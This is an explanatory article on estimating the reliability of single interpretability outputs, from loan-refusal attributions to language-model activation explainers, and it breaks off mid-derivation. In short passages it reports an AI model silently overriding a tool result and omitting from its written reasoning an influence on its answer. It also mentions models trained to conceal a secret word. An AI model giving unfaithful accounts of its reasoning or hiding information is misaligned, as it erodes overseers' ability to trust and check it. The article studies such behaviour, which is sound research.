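# Reliability Estimates for Individual Interpretability Outputs

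## What interpretability methods produce, and how a single output can be wrong

Interpretability is the study of how a machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. Many of its methods explain one output at a time. They might identify which parts of a loan application lowered its score, or describe what a language model represents internally at a particular word. The model being studied is called the target model, and the method or second model that produces the explanation is called the explainer. An explainer's result usually has the same form whether it is right or wrong. Researchers tend to test explainers on many inputs and publish an average, but a person who has to act on an explanation has only that one result.

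### A loan refusal and a line of verse

US lenders must disclose their principal reasons for refusing an application, according to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rules. When a model made the decision, those reasons can come from an attribution, an explanation that gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, work through such a refusal using simulated credit records. The applicant has one account 90 or more days past due and uses 53% of a $30,809 revolving credit limit. The attribution splits the gap between this applicant's risk score and the scores of applicants who narrowly passed into contributions from six parts of the credit record. Scores are in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of default, so a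 contribution of 1.87 multiplies the odds by about 6.5. Sudjianto and Burakov computed the attribution twice, first against 50 narrowly passing applicants drawn at random and then against the 50 whose records the model treats as most similar to the applicant's.

| Part of the record | Against random passing applicants | Against similar passing applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency (late payments) | +1.87 | +0.61 |
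| Revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Age of credit file | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Recent credit seeking | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Installment debt | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public record | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The applicant and the model are the same in both columns, yet the main reason for refusal changes from late payments to revolving credit. The similar applicants all have late payments too, so lateness separates them less from this applicant, and on average they use only 27% of their credit limits. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was so large, but the top reason changed for 32% of the refusals they simulated. A notice that names late payments is correct for one comparison group and wrong for another, and a bare list of reasons omits the group.

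The other case concerns a language model, which holds a vector of numbers called an activation at each layer and each position in a text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models in which one describes an activation in text and the other rebuilds the activation from that text. They gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and used the NLA to describe the activation at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. According to the description, the verse was heading for the word "rabbit".

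There is evidence for that claim. The researchers rewrote the description so that the rabbit became a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the rescaled difference to the target model's own activation. "Mouse" and "house" then became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that it might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely in general. The original description also wrongly places a phrase about "Wearing my white jacket" in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, gives that phrase as an example of how these descriptions can be wrong. This is a confabulation, a fluent claim with no basis in the input or the model, and it appears a few lines away from the experimentally supported claim and is worded just as confidently.

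### The kinds of explanation

Attributions are the oldest of the outputs discussed here, and three ideas lie behind most of them.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates the target model with a simple model that only has to be accurate near one input. For a text, LIME makes many copies with random words removed, runs the target model on each copy, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. If f is the target model, g the linear model and z a copy of the input x, LIME minimises the sum over copies of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))². The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) falls with the distance D from the original, and σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. LIME limits the number of words in the linear model to keep it readable, and the fitted coefficients are the explanation.

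Shapley values, which come from game theory, are defined by adding features one at a time, starting from none. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proves that among attributions that add up to the output, only Shapley values have a short list of desirable properties. The number of feature subsets doubles with each new feature, so most software estimates the average from a sample. Few models accept inputs with missing features, so the method also needs a way to represent an absent feature. A common shortcut is to fill in values drawn as if the features were independent, which for a credit record could pair a balance with a utilization rate that contradicts it.

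Gradient methods credit each feature by how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a tiny network for which this fails. Its output rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the input x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although x is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0. The paper's remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight path from a baseline input to the actual one. With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on half the path and 0 on the other half, and multiplying the average of ½ by the distance of 2 gives x the full credit of 1.

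Two respectable methods can disagree even when both are calculated correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. Its output rises from 0 to 1 when the numbers change from a baseline of (0, 0) to an input of (1, 3). Shapley values change one number at a time and split the credit equally, because the whole rise comes from whichever number is changed second. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the number that ends at 1, because it is the smaller one throughout the path. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

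Other methods analyse the network's internals. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features, each of which is supposed to stand for something recognisable. A person or another model then labels each feature, usually from the texts on which it is most active, so the label can be wrong even when the sum is accurate. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts that researchers say carries out a given behaviour. For a single output, researchers can draw an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one after rigging a code tool to return 492 for a calculation whose answer is 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91", computed before the tool ran, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output.

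NLAs are one kind of explainer that describes activations in words. Another is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about a different model's activations. Researchers must train it on activations whose content they already know, and it has to generalise to activations whose content nobody knows.

The last kind of output is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. It takes no extra work to obtain and reads like an explanation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether the written steps capture the model's internal decision process. They can omit something that influenced the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, it always gave one. When they added to its instructions a line of code that rewarded even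 numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the target model computed, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often conflated the two. They argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one.

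One explanation in the loan case is faithful but looks wrong. The applicant's oldest account is more than 24 years old, yet in the first attribution the age of the file contributes +0.40 toward higher risk. A credit officer would probably take this for a bug, but Sudjianto and Burakov designed their simulation so that younger files carry lower risk when utilization is high. The same calculation on the true risk formula gives 0.46.

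The opposite error, a convincing explanation that does not reflect the model's reasoning, is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees such an explanation alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also show why an explanation that helps users may still not reflect the model's reasoning. Suppose an explainer highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, even though every explanation would be false.

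Language models make the problem worse because they are good at producing fluent text. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human preferences may work against faithful self-explanation. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that a persuasive explanation can hide a model's reliance on spurious correlations.

Plausibility can still be useful evidence. In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) asked GPT-4 to pick the words that ought to matter for a classifier's output, without access to the classifier. They then replaced the chosen words and measured how far the log probability of the predicted class fell. On news texts with a BERT classifier, the average fall was 5.97 for words chosen by Shapley values, 3.51 for LIME, 3.27 for GPT-4's guesses and 0.96 for integrated gradients, even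 though integrated gradients uses the classifier's own gradients. GPT-4 probably did well because, on ordinary topic labelling, the classifier uses the words a person would use. An overseer checking whether a model has gone wrong, however, is looking for cases where the model doesn't use those words.

Tests of faithfulness can conflict. The sufficiency test keeps only the words an explanation selects and checks that the prediction still holds. The comprehensiveness test deletes those words and checks that the prediction no longer holds. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word is enough for the classifier. The explanation "superb" then passes the sufficiency test perfectly and fails the comprehensiveness test completely. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these two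 tests and a third common one can disagree with one another about which of two explanations is more faithful. It concludes that the setting has to justify the choice of test, and applies this to US loan refusals, where the law requires the stated reasons to be faithful. A claim that an explanation is "90% likely to be faithful" is therefore incomplete unless it names the test.

### Accuracy, confidence and faithfulness

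Three questions about a single case are easy to confuse: whether the target model's prediction is right, whether the model is confident in it, and whether the explanation is faithful. The answer to one is weak evidence about the other two.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". Although most of the predictions were right, the explanation was useful because it exposed the bad reasons behind them. A developer tracing a mistake also needs a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg reject tests of faithfulness that rely on the correct answer to the task.

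An explanation can fail even when the model is confident. In the small network with the flat stretch, the plain gradient is zero at x = 2 because the output there is already 1, its maximum.

A more accurate model does not necessarily give more dependable explanations. Sudjianto and Burakov compared attributions from their fitted model with attributions from the true risk formula, using the same comparison group of applicants for both. Replacing the model with the true formula changed the top reason for 6.8% of refusals, whereas changing the comparison group changed it for 32%.

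### Sources of error

An individual explanation can go wrong in at least five ways:

- LIME and most Shapley software query the target model on a random sample of altered inputs, and a fresh sample can give different numbers.
- The user has to choose settings such as the width of the neighbourhood, the baseline or the comparison group, and another defensible choice can change the answer.
- An explainer that works through a stand-in, such as LIME's linear model or an SAE's sum of features, misses whatever the stand-in cannot express.
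- Deleting or mixing features creates inputs unlike anything in the target model's training data, and a trained explainer can itself meet activations unlike those it learned from.
- An explainer that writes text can invent.

More computation reliably reduces only the sampling error. The loan attributions had no sampling error once the comparison applicants were fixed, because an exact calculation for six parts of a record takes only 64 model evaluations per comparison. Even so, the top reason depended on which comparison group was chosen.

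Some apparent errors in an explanation come from the model rather than the explainer. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2024) describes two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium intake who receive the same prediction but different top features. The gradients may be exactly right for both patients, because the model's decision boundary can twist sharply between them. The paper therefore separates the explainer's estimation error from the complexity of the decision boundary. An explanation affected only by boundary complexity is correct for its own input but a poor guide to nearby inputs.

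### Average quality and the single case

Suppose an explainer is right on 80% of a test set of 1,000 inputs. It could reach that figure by being right on 95% of 800 common inputs (760) and 20% of 200 rare ones (40). The published 80% is then badly misleading for a rare input, and 160 of the 200 errors fall on rare inputs. If an overseer reviews cases because they looked odd, and half of those cases are rare, the explainer is right on 57.5% of them. Another explainer could be right on 80% of every kind of input, and the average would not distinguish the two.

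The numbers are invented, but explanation quality does vary in this way. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) built artificial data in which a decision tree divides the inputs into six regions, and a different set of three of the eight features determines the label in each region. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region. For three of the six points, LIME mostly picked the features that divide the regions and missed the ones that mattered locally. For one of those three, LIME identified the right features when it sampled ten times closer to the point. The test is imperfect because the known answer describes the data, and the forest may have learned something slightly different. Sundararajan and colleagues had the same problem and could not think of an experiment that would distinguish errors in the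 model from errors in the attribution method.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explainer to fail on some inputs, since an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They propose asking how confident we can be that the explanation of a specific decision is faithful. An explainer that fails on some inputs would still be usable where that confidence was high. Ribeiro and colleagues had already suggested a possible measure for LIME, which is to show the user how well the linear approximation fits its own samples. This would warn of a poor fit but would not reveal that the samples came from too wide a neighbourhood, whose width Zhang and colleagues had to change.

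## How a reliability score is defined and graded

A reliability score is a number meant to predict whether a single explanation is correct. It is a function r(x, f, e) that can depend on the input x, the target model f and the explanation e. Let c be 1 if the explanation is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The ideal score would be the probability that c = 1 given x, f and e. Most actual scores are only meant to be higher for explanations that are more likely to be correct.

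In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) define a stability rate for explanations that select a few features of the input. They hide all the other features, restore up to a set number of them at random, and record how often the prediction stays the same. An explanation with a high stability rate could still be wrong, so someone has to check whether this score, or any other candidate, predicts correctness. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proposes a score based on how well the attributions of several models agree when the models make equivalent predictions. It suggests trusting explanations that score above 0.7, but describes the score as a heuristic with no formal guarantees and notes that the thresholds may not carry over to new settings.

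Checking a score requires the value of c for a batch of explanations, but c is rarely observable. Researchers use four substitutes: they alter the input and watch the output, run a calculation that takes more compute, plant a known answer in the target model, or ask people.

### Deletion tests

In a deletion test, the evaluator ranks the features by attribution, gradually replaces them with filler, highest-ranked first, and records the model's output after each step. If the explanation found the features that matter, the output should fall quickly and the area under the output curve should be small. An insertion test starts from an input of only filler and restores the top-ranked features first. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) alters 5% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at each of 20 steps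 and tracks how often the predicted class changes rather than how far its probability falls.

The weakness is that altered inputs may be unlike anything in the model's training data. If a classifier's confidence drops after a third of a photograph is turned grey, the cause may be the loss of important pixels or the grey itself. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that behaviour on such inputs depends partly on chance factors such as the network's random starting weights, which users don't expect an explanation to reflect.

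The choice of filler can determine which explanation scores best in a deletion test. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran these tests on more than 15 attribution methods, using over 2,000 photographs and a standard image classifier. When they changed only the filler, trying noise, single values, local averages and others, the ranking of the methods changed.

This happens even with a linear model. For f = 3a + b at a = 1 and b = 5, setting a to zero moves the output by 3 and setting b to zero moves it by 5, so an explanation that ranks b first scores better on the test. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 moves the output by 1.5 on average for a and by 0.5 for b, so an explanation that ranks a first scores better. Picard and colleagues prove more generally that, on linear models, integrated gradients are among the methods with the best possible deletion score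 when the filler is zero, while plain gradients are among the best when it is uniform noise.

Insertion tests gave steadier rankings, but Picard and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the test. About 80% of the insertion score builds up while the image is still far from natural, so the test mostly measures how quickly an explanation makes the image resemble those the classifier was trained on. None of the fillers they tried both removed the information and kept the images natural. With most fillers, the classifier confidently assigned a class to an image made only of filler.

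*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises several attempted repairs. A test called ROAR retrains the model on the altered inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar. However, the retrained network is a different model, so an explanation could be faithful to one and not the other. A later test, ROAD, fills the gaps with estimated values instead of retraining. The shape of the deleted region can also reveal the class, a problem that ROAD's developers identified.

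Experiments inside a network have a similar weakness. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many ways of editing activations push them outside the range the network naturally produces, and notes that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. The evidence for the "rabbit" claim came from editing an activation, so this caveat applies to it too.

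Deletion tests are also less reliable on single explanations than on averages over many. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied measures of consistency from psychological testing to tests of individual saliency maps, which are attributions drawn over an image, and found that the tests can be statistically unreliable and inconsistent. An unreliable test can still compare two methods over thousands of images if its errors average out, but grading a reliability score is harder because it requires judging each explanation. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, applied eight metrics, including a deletion test, to attributions that explain a model's uncertainty, and concluded that no one metric was sufficient.

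### Reference computations, planted answers and human labels

When an explainer approximates a well-defined quantity, an evaluator can compute that quantity exactly and measure the error. The exact Shapley value of feature j, in the form used by Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, is the sum over all feature subsets S that leave out j of

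|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · (v(S with j) − v(S)),

where n is the number of features and v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their actual values. Twenty features have about a million subsets and 30 have about a billion. Nobody would pay for this on every input, but an evaluator might pay for it on a few hundred inputs to find out whether a cheap score predicts the error of a cheap approximation.

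Comparing an approximation with an exact reference shows only whether it is close to the quantity it is defined to estimate. A score that perfectly predicted sampling error would have been at its maximum for both versions of the loan attribution.

An evaluator can also train the target model to contain a known answer. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested activation oracles on models trained to conceal a secret word, so they could mark every answer right or wrong without a judge. But knowledge planted by a short burst of training may not resemble what a model learns by itself. The oracles' accuracy also varied by an order of magnitude between planted words, so a score that does well on one set of planted answers may do badly on another.

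People can label explanations of any kind, but they can't see the model's computation either. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label reasoning traces for faithfulness, and acknowledge that the labels rest on visible signs because the model's internal reasoning can't be observed. Agreement between the experts was high, with a kappa of 81 to 97 depending on the subject (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 100 is perfect), but this was after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve.

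A good result against one of these substitutes shows only that the score predicts that substitute. If people supply the labels, for example, a high grade may mean that the score detects implausible explanations rather than unfaithful ones. Good results against two substitutes with unrelated weaknesses, such as a deletion test and a planted answer, are more convincing.

### What an attribution alone cannot reveal

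Some reliability scores can be ruled out before any testing. A theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for many uses, an attribution's reliability cannot in general be judged from its own numbers, such as by trusting it more when one feature dominates.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline, which may be one input or a dataset. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

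Suppose a user wants to know what happens to the output when one feature changes by at most δ and the others stay put. The user has two possibilities in mind, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls", and has to choose between them using only the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues make two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes some values of it more than δ away.
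- The class of models that the target might belong to is rich enough. For either possibility, it contains the models that behave that way within δ and are made of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Sensitivity is the chance of correctly detecting a fall, and specificity is the chance of correctly recognising a rise, each taken for the model in the class where it is lowest. The theorem is that specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity for every decision rule. A rule guaranteed to detect at least 90% of falls can therefore be guaranteed to recognise at most 10% of rises. Guessing "fall" at random 90% of the time achieves the same rates.

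The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but have the same attribution. Suppose there is one feature, with input 1 and baseline 0. Model A is f(z) = z. Model B rises as 1.5z until z = 0.8 and then falls as 2 − z. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But a small increase in the feature from its input value raises A's output and lowers B's.

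Shapley values are arguably meant only to divide up the gap between an output and a baseline, and an attribution of 1 does that correctly for both models. That is enough for a loan notice that explains why an applicant scored worse than a named comparison group, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what to change. Researchers do use attributions to answer such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival comparison.

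The theorem concerns the worst case, and the methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. For 20 inputs per network, they moved one feature at a time up and down by 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment, both at predicting the direction of the change and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

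Suppose the user reads a positive attribution as "more of this feature raises the output". This reading is right for model A and wrong for model B, but a reliability score computed from the attribution is the same for both. Adding the input or the prediction to the calculation doesn't help, because the theorem holds the input fixed and both models make the same prediction in this example. The score has to use the target model in some other way.

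One extra query at an input of 1.1 separates the two models, because model A outputs 1.1 and model B outputs 0.9. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it limits only what a user can learn from the attribution, and a query measures the local behaviour directly. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how many queries are enough to detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature, given a known limit L on how fast its output can change. To detect an output change of ε as the feature moves by up to δ, n random queries have a sensitivity of 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that move together, and ten features need about 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%.

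Günther and colleagues later reached a broader negative result. They call an explanation informative if learning it narrows the models the target could be to a set that is less flexible by a standard measure. By this definition, neither gradients of an arbitrary smooth function nor Shapley values of an arbitrary decision tree are informative. Both become informative for simple enough models, such as shallow trees. Gradients also become informative if the user is assured that they hold throughout a neighbourhood of the input. Some reliability scores are meant to provide evidence of this, so a good one could make an explanation more informative as well as grade it.

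### Calibration and ranking

Once an evaluator has a substitute for c, they can separately measure whether the score can be read as a probability and whether correct explanations score higher than wrong ones.

A score is calibrated if, among explanations that score 0.8, 80% are correct, and likewise for every other value. Expected calibration error measures how far the scores are from this. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual version, in which the evaluator sorts the explanations by score into bins of equal width, often ten, and finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of explanations that are correct. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of explanations in each bin.

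AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct explanation scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The Brier score is the average of (r − c)², so lower is better. It depends on both calibration and ranking.

An explainer that is right 40% of the time could have either of two extreme reliability scores. One is 0.40 for every explanation. The other is 0.95 for every correct explanation and 0.85 for every wrong one.

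| Measure | 0.40 for all | 0.95 if correct, 0.85 if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.53 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.43 |

A constant score of 0.40 has no calibration error when 40% of the explanations are correct, but it can't help anyone choose between them. A score that gives every correct explanation 0.95 and every wrong one 0.85 separates the two groups perfectly, but its calibration error is 0.4 × |1 − 0.95| + 0.6 × |0 − 0.85| = 0.02 + 0.51 = 0.53, nearly all of it from the wrong explanations. The constant also has the better Brier score. Torrielli and colleagues report both calibration error and AUROC because a constant score close to the overall accuracy can have a low calibration error.

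The calibration error also depends on the number of bins. With five bins instead of ten, 0.95 and 0.85 fall into the same bin, where the average score is 0.89 and 40% of the explanations are correct. The error drops to 0.49, although no score has changed.

Low calibration error can also hide the problem with averages described earlier. In that example, an explainer was right on 95% of common inputs and 20% of rare ones. Giving every explanation a score of 0.80 would produce zero calibration error over the whole test set, but the score would be far too high for every rare input. An evaluator can catch this by measuring calibration separately for common and rare inputs, but only if they think to separate them.

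### Acting only on high scores

An overseer can set a threshold and ignore explanations that score below it, which researchers call selective prediction. The answer rate is the share of explanations that pass, and lowering the threshold raises it. Plotting the error among accepted explanations against the answer rate shows how much accuracy the overseer gains by being more selective.

Suppose four correct explanations score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and six wrong ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. A correct explanation wins 20 of the 24 possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.83. The error changes with the answer rate as follows:

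| Answer rate | Accepted explanations that are wrong | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| 30% | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| 40% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 70% | 3 of 7 | 43% |
| 100% | 6 of 10 | 60% |

A perfect ranking would have no errors up to an answer rate of 40%, because 40% of the explanations are correct, but above that rate it would have to accept some wrong ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses this ideal curve as a benchmark. If a is the explainer's overall accuracy, the lowest possible error at an answer rate q above a is 1 − a/q, which is 43% at an answer rate of 70%. The imperfect ranking in the table has the same error as the ideal one by that point.

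AUROC can't replace this curve because it doesn't depend on how often the explainer is right. Suppose a threshold accepts 90% of correct explanations and 10% of wrong ones. If 40% of all explanations are correct, 14% of the accepted ones are wrong. If only 5% are correct, 68% of the accepted ones are wrong, although the score separates right from wrong just as well. The second case could easily arise in a search for rare hidden behaviour.

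To compare scores across all thresholds, researchers often use the area under the curve. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that this area gives too much weight to errors with the highest scores. With ten explanations, moving a wrong one from first to second place reduces the area by 0.1, but moving it from ninth to tenth reduces it by only 0.011. The paper proposes dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all explanations, rather than the number accepted, so that moving an error down one place always reduces the area by the same amount. In its benchmark of image classifiers, switching to this measure changed the ranking of scoring methods on five of six datasets. An overseer with a fixed threshold needs only the error and the answer rate at that threshold. Conformal prediction, a family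 of statistical methods, can choose thresholds with a guarantee.

### Recalibration

A score with poor calibration but a good ranking is easy to repair. In post hoc recalibration, an evaluator uses explanations with known labels to fit a function that turns the raw score into a probability. Guo and colleagues describe the common choices. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. Histogram binning replaces each score with the share of correct cases in its bin, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Temperature scaling divides the explainer's raw outputs by a single number before converting them to probabilities.

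All of these recalibration methods need labels, which come from a substitute for the truth, so any weaknesses in that substitute also affect the recalibrated scores. The methods also assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones.

Recalibration would turn 0.95 into 1 and 0.85 into 0, making the second of the two extreme scores perfect on every measure. It cannot improve the constant 0.40, because a strictly increasing rescaling keeps the explanations in the same order. The error at each answer rate and the AUROC therefore stay the same.

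A step function can even make the ranking worse, because it gives the same value to some scores that used to differ. For example, histogram binning could divide the ten explanations above into one bin for scores up to 0.5 and another for higher scores. The upper bin has three correct explanations out of four and the lower bin has one out of six, so the new scores are 0.75 and 0.17. These scores are perfectly calibrated on the ten cases, but the AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.79.

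Temperature scaling is a partial exception when the explainer chooses among three or more answers and its top probability serves as the score. Suppose it gives three answers probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0 in one case, and 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 in another. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales them to add up to 1. The top probabilities become 0.88 and 0.92, which reverses the order of the two cases. Rabanser and Papernot report that such reordering brings only small gains. In their tests on image classifiers, temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the gap to the ideal curve largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most.

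Improving the ranking therefore requires new information about the individual case, which could come from other models, further queries or the network's internal state. Even a good ranking may get worse when the inputs change. Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap widened as they corrupted images more severely, and tests on tissue images from a different hospital system also showed a substantial gap. An overseer who recalibrates a score on planted answers and then uses it on a model's natural behaviour is also changing the inputs, usually without labels to measure how much accuracy is lost.

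## Error bars for attributions computed by sampling

When an attribution is computed from random samples, ordinary statistics can turn the variation among the samples into an error bar, which estimates how far the result might be from what an unlimited number of samples would give. The calculation needs no labelled explanations and little extra computation.

### Why two runs differ

Each run of LIME fits a linear model to a new set of copies of the input with random parts removed, so the coefficients differ slightly from run to run. If the target model responded exactly linearly to the missing parts, any sufficiently varied set of copies would give the same coefficients, so the variation comes from the part of the response that the linear model can't fit.

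Sampled Shapley values vary for a similar reason. The exact formula given earlier is a weighted average of v(S with j) − v(S), where v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S keep their actual values. The weight on each subset S is the chance of drawing it by picking a size at random and then picking a subset of that size at random from the features other than j. Software can therefore estimate the Shapley value from n such draws:

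φ̂ⱼ = (1/n) Σ (v(Sᵢ with j) − v(Sᵢ)).

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) explains that this estimate is right on average, but any one run depends on the subsets it happened to draw. In the earlier example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, each number has a Shapley value of 0.5. But a single draw for the first number gives 1 if the second has already changed and 0 if it hasn't, so ten draws average exactly 0.5 only about a quarter of the time.

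The values of v(S) are usually estimates too. Software fills in the absent features from a background dataset, often 100 rows of the training data, and a different choice of rows changes v(S).

Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates all the Shapley values at once by fitting a linear model to v(S) for a sample of subsets. The subsets are weighted so that a fit to all of them would give the exact values. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) ran it 250 times on one income prediction and found that nearly all of the error came from variation between runs rather than bias.

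### How many samples a ranking needs

Suppose the draws for each of two features have a standard deviation of 0.4. The average of 100 draws then has a standard error of 0.4/√100 = 0.04. If the estimates are 0.12 and 0.08, their 95% intervals are 0.12 ± 0.08 and 0.08 ± 0.08, which overlap heavily. If the estimates are independent, their difference of 0.04 has a standard error of √(0.04² + 0.04²) = 0.057 and a 95% margin of 0.11. The difference is smaller than its margin, so 100 draws per feature are too few to justify the order a ranked list would show.

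More draws help slowly, because the standard error falls with the square root of n. Goldwasser and Hooker give the number of draws per feature at which the 95% margin shrinks to the size of the gap:

n = (1.96/gap)² · (σ₁² + σ₂²).

With a gap of 0.04 and standard deviations of 0.4, this is 49² × 0.32, or about 770 draws per feature. If the true gap is 0.04, a fresh run of that size will still give a smaller gap, and so no clear result, about half the time. For an 80% chance of a clear result, the user needs about 1,570 draws per feature.

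The user also cannot keep adding draws and stop as soon as the ranking looks significant, because every extra check is another chance of a false result. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. One is a stricter test that stays valid however often the user checks. The other is to discard the draws for any two features the test fails to separate, and start again on those two with a larger sample.

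They also checked rankings after the fact, on five datasets with 30 inputs each and 50 runs per input. The share of runs with a wrongly confirmed ranking stayed within the guaranteed limit in every setting. But on German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, the test could not confirm even the top feature at the 95% level for more than a quarter of the inputs.

Covert and Lee propose stopping Kernel SHAP when the largest standard error falls below a small share, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest Shapley values. Because the variance falls in proportion to 1/n, an early estimate of it can be used to forecast how many samples the run will need. If the standard deviation per sample is 0.4 and the Shapley values span 0.5, the standard error has to fall to 0.005, which takes 6,400 samples. Features less than about 0.014 apart would still be too close to rank.

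*shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, extends this rule to batches of inputs by taking the median across the batch. Sampling can therefore stop while up to half of the explanations are still too noisy, possibly including the one a user plans to act on.

### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, get error bars for LIME and Kernel SHAP by treating the linear fit as a Bayesian regression. They call the results BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. Let z be a copy of the input, written as a list of ones for the parts it keeps and zeros for the parts it lacks. The regression assumes that

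f(z) = φ·z + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²/π(z)).

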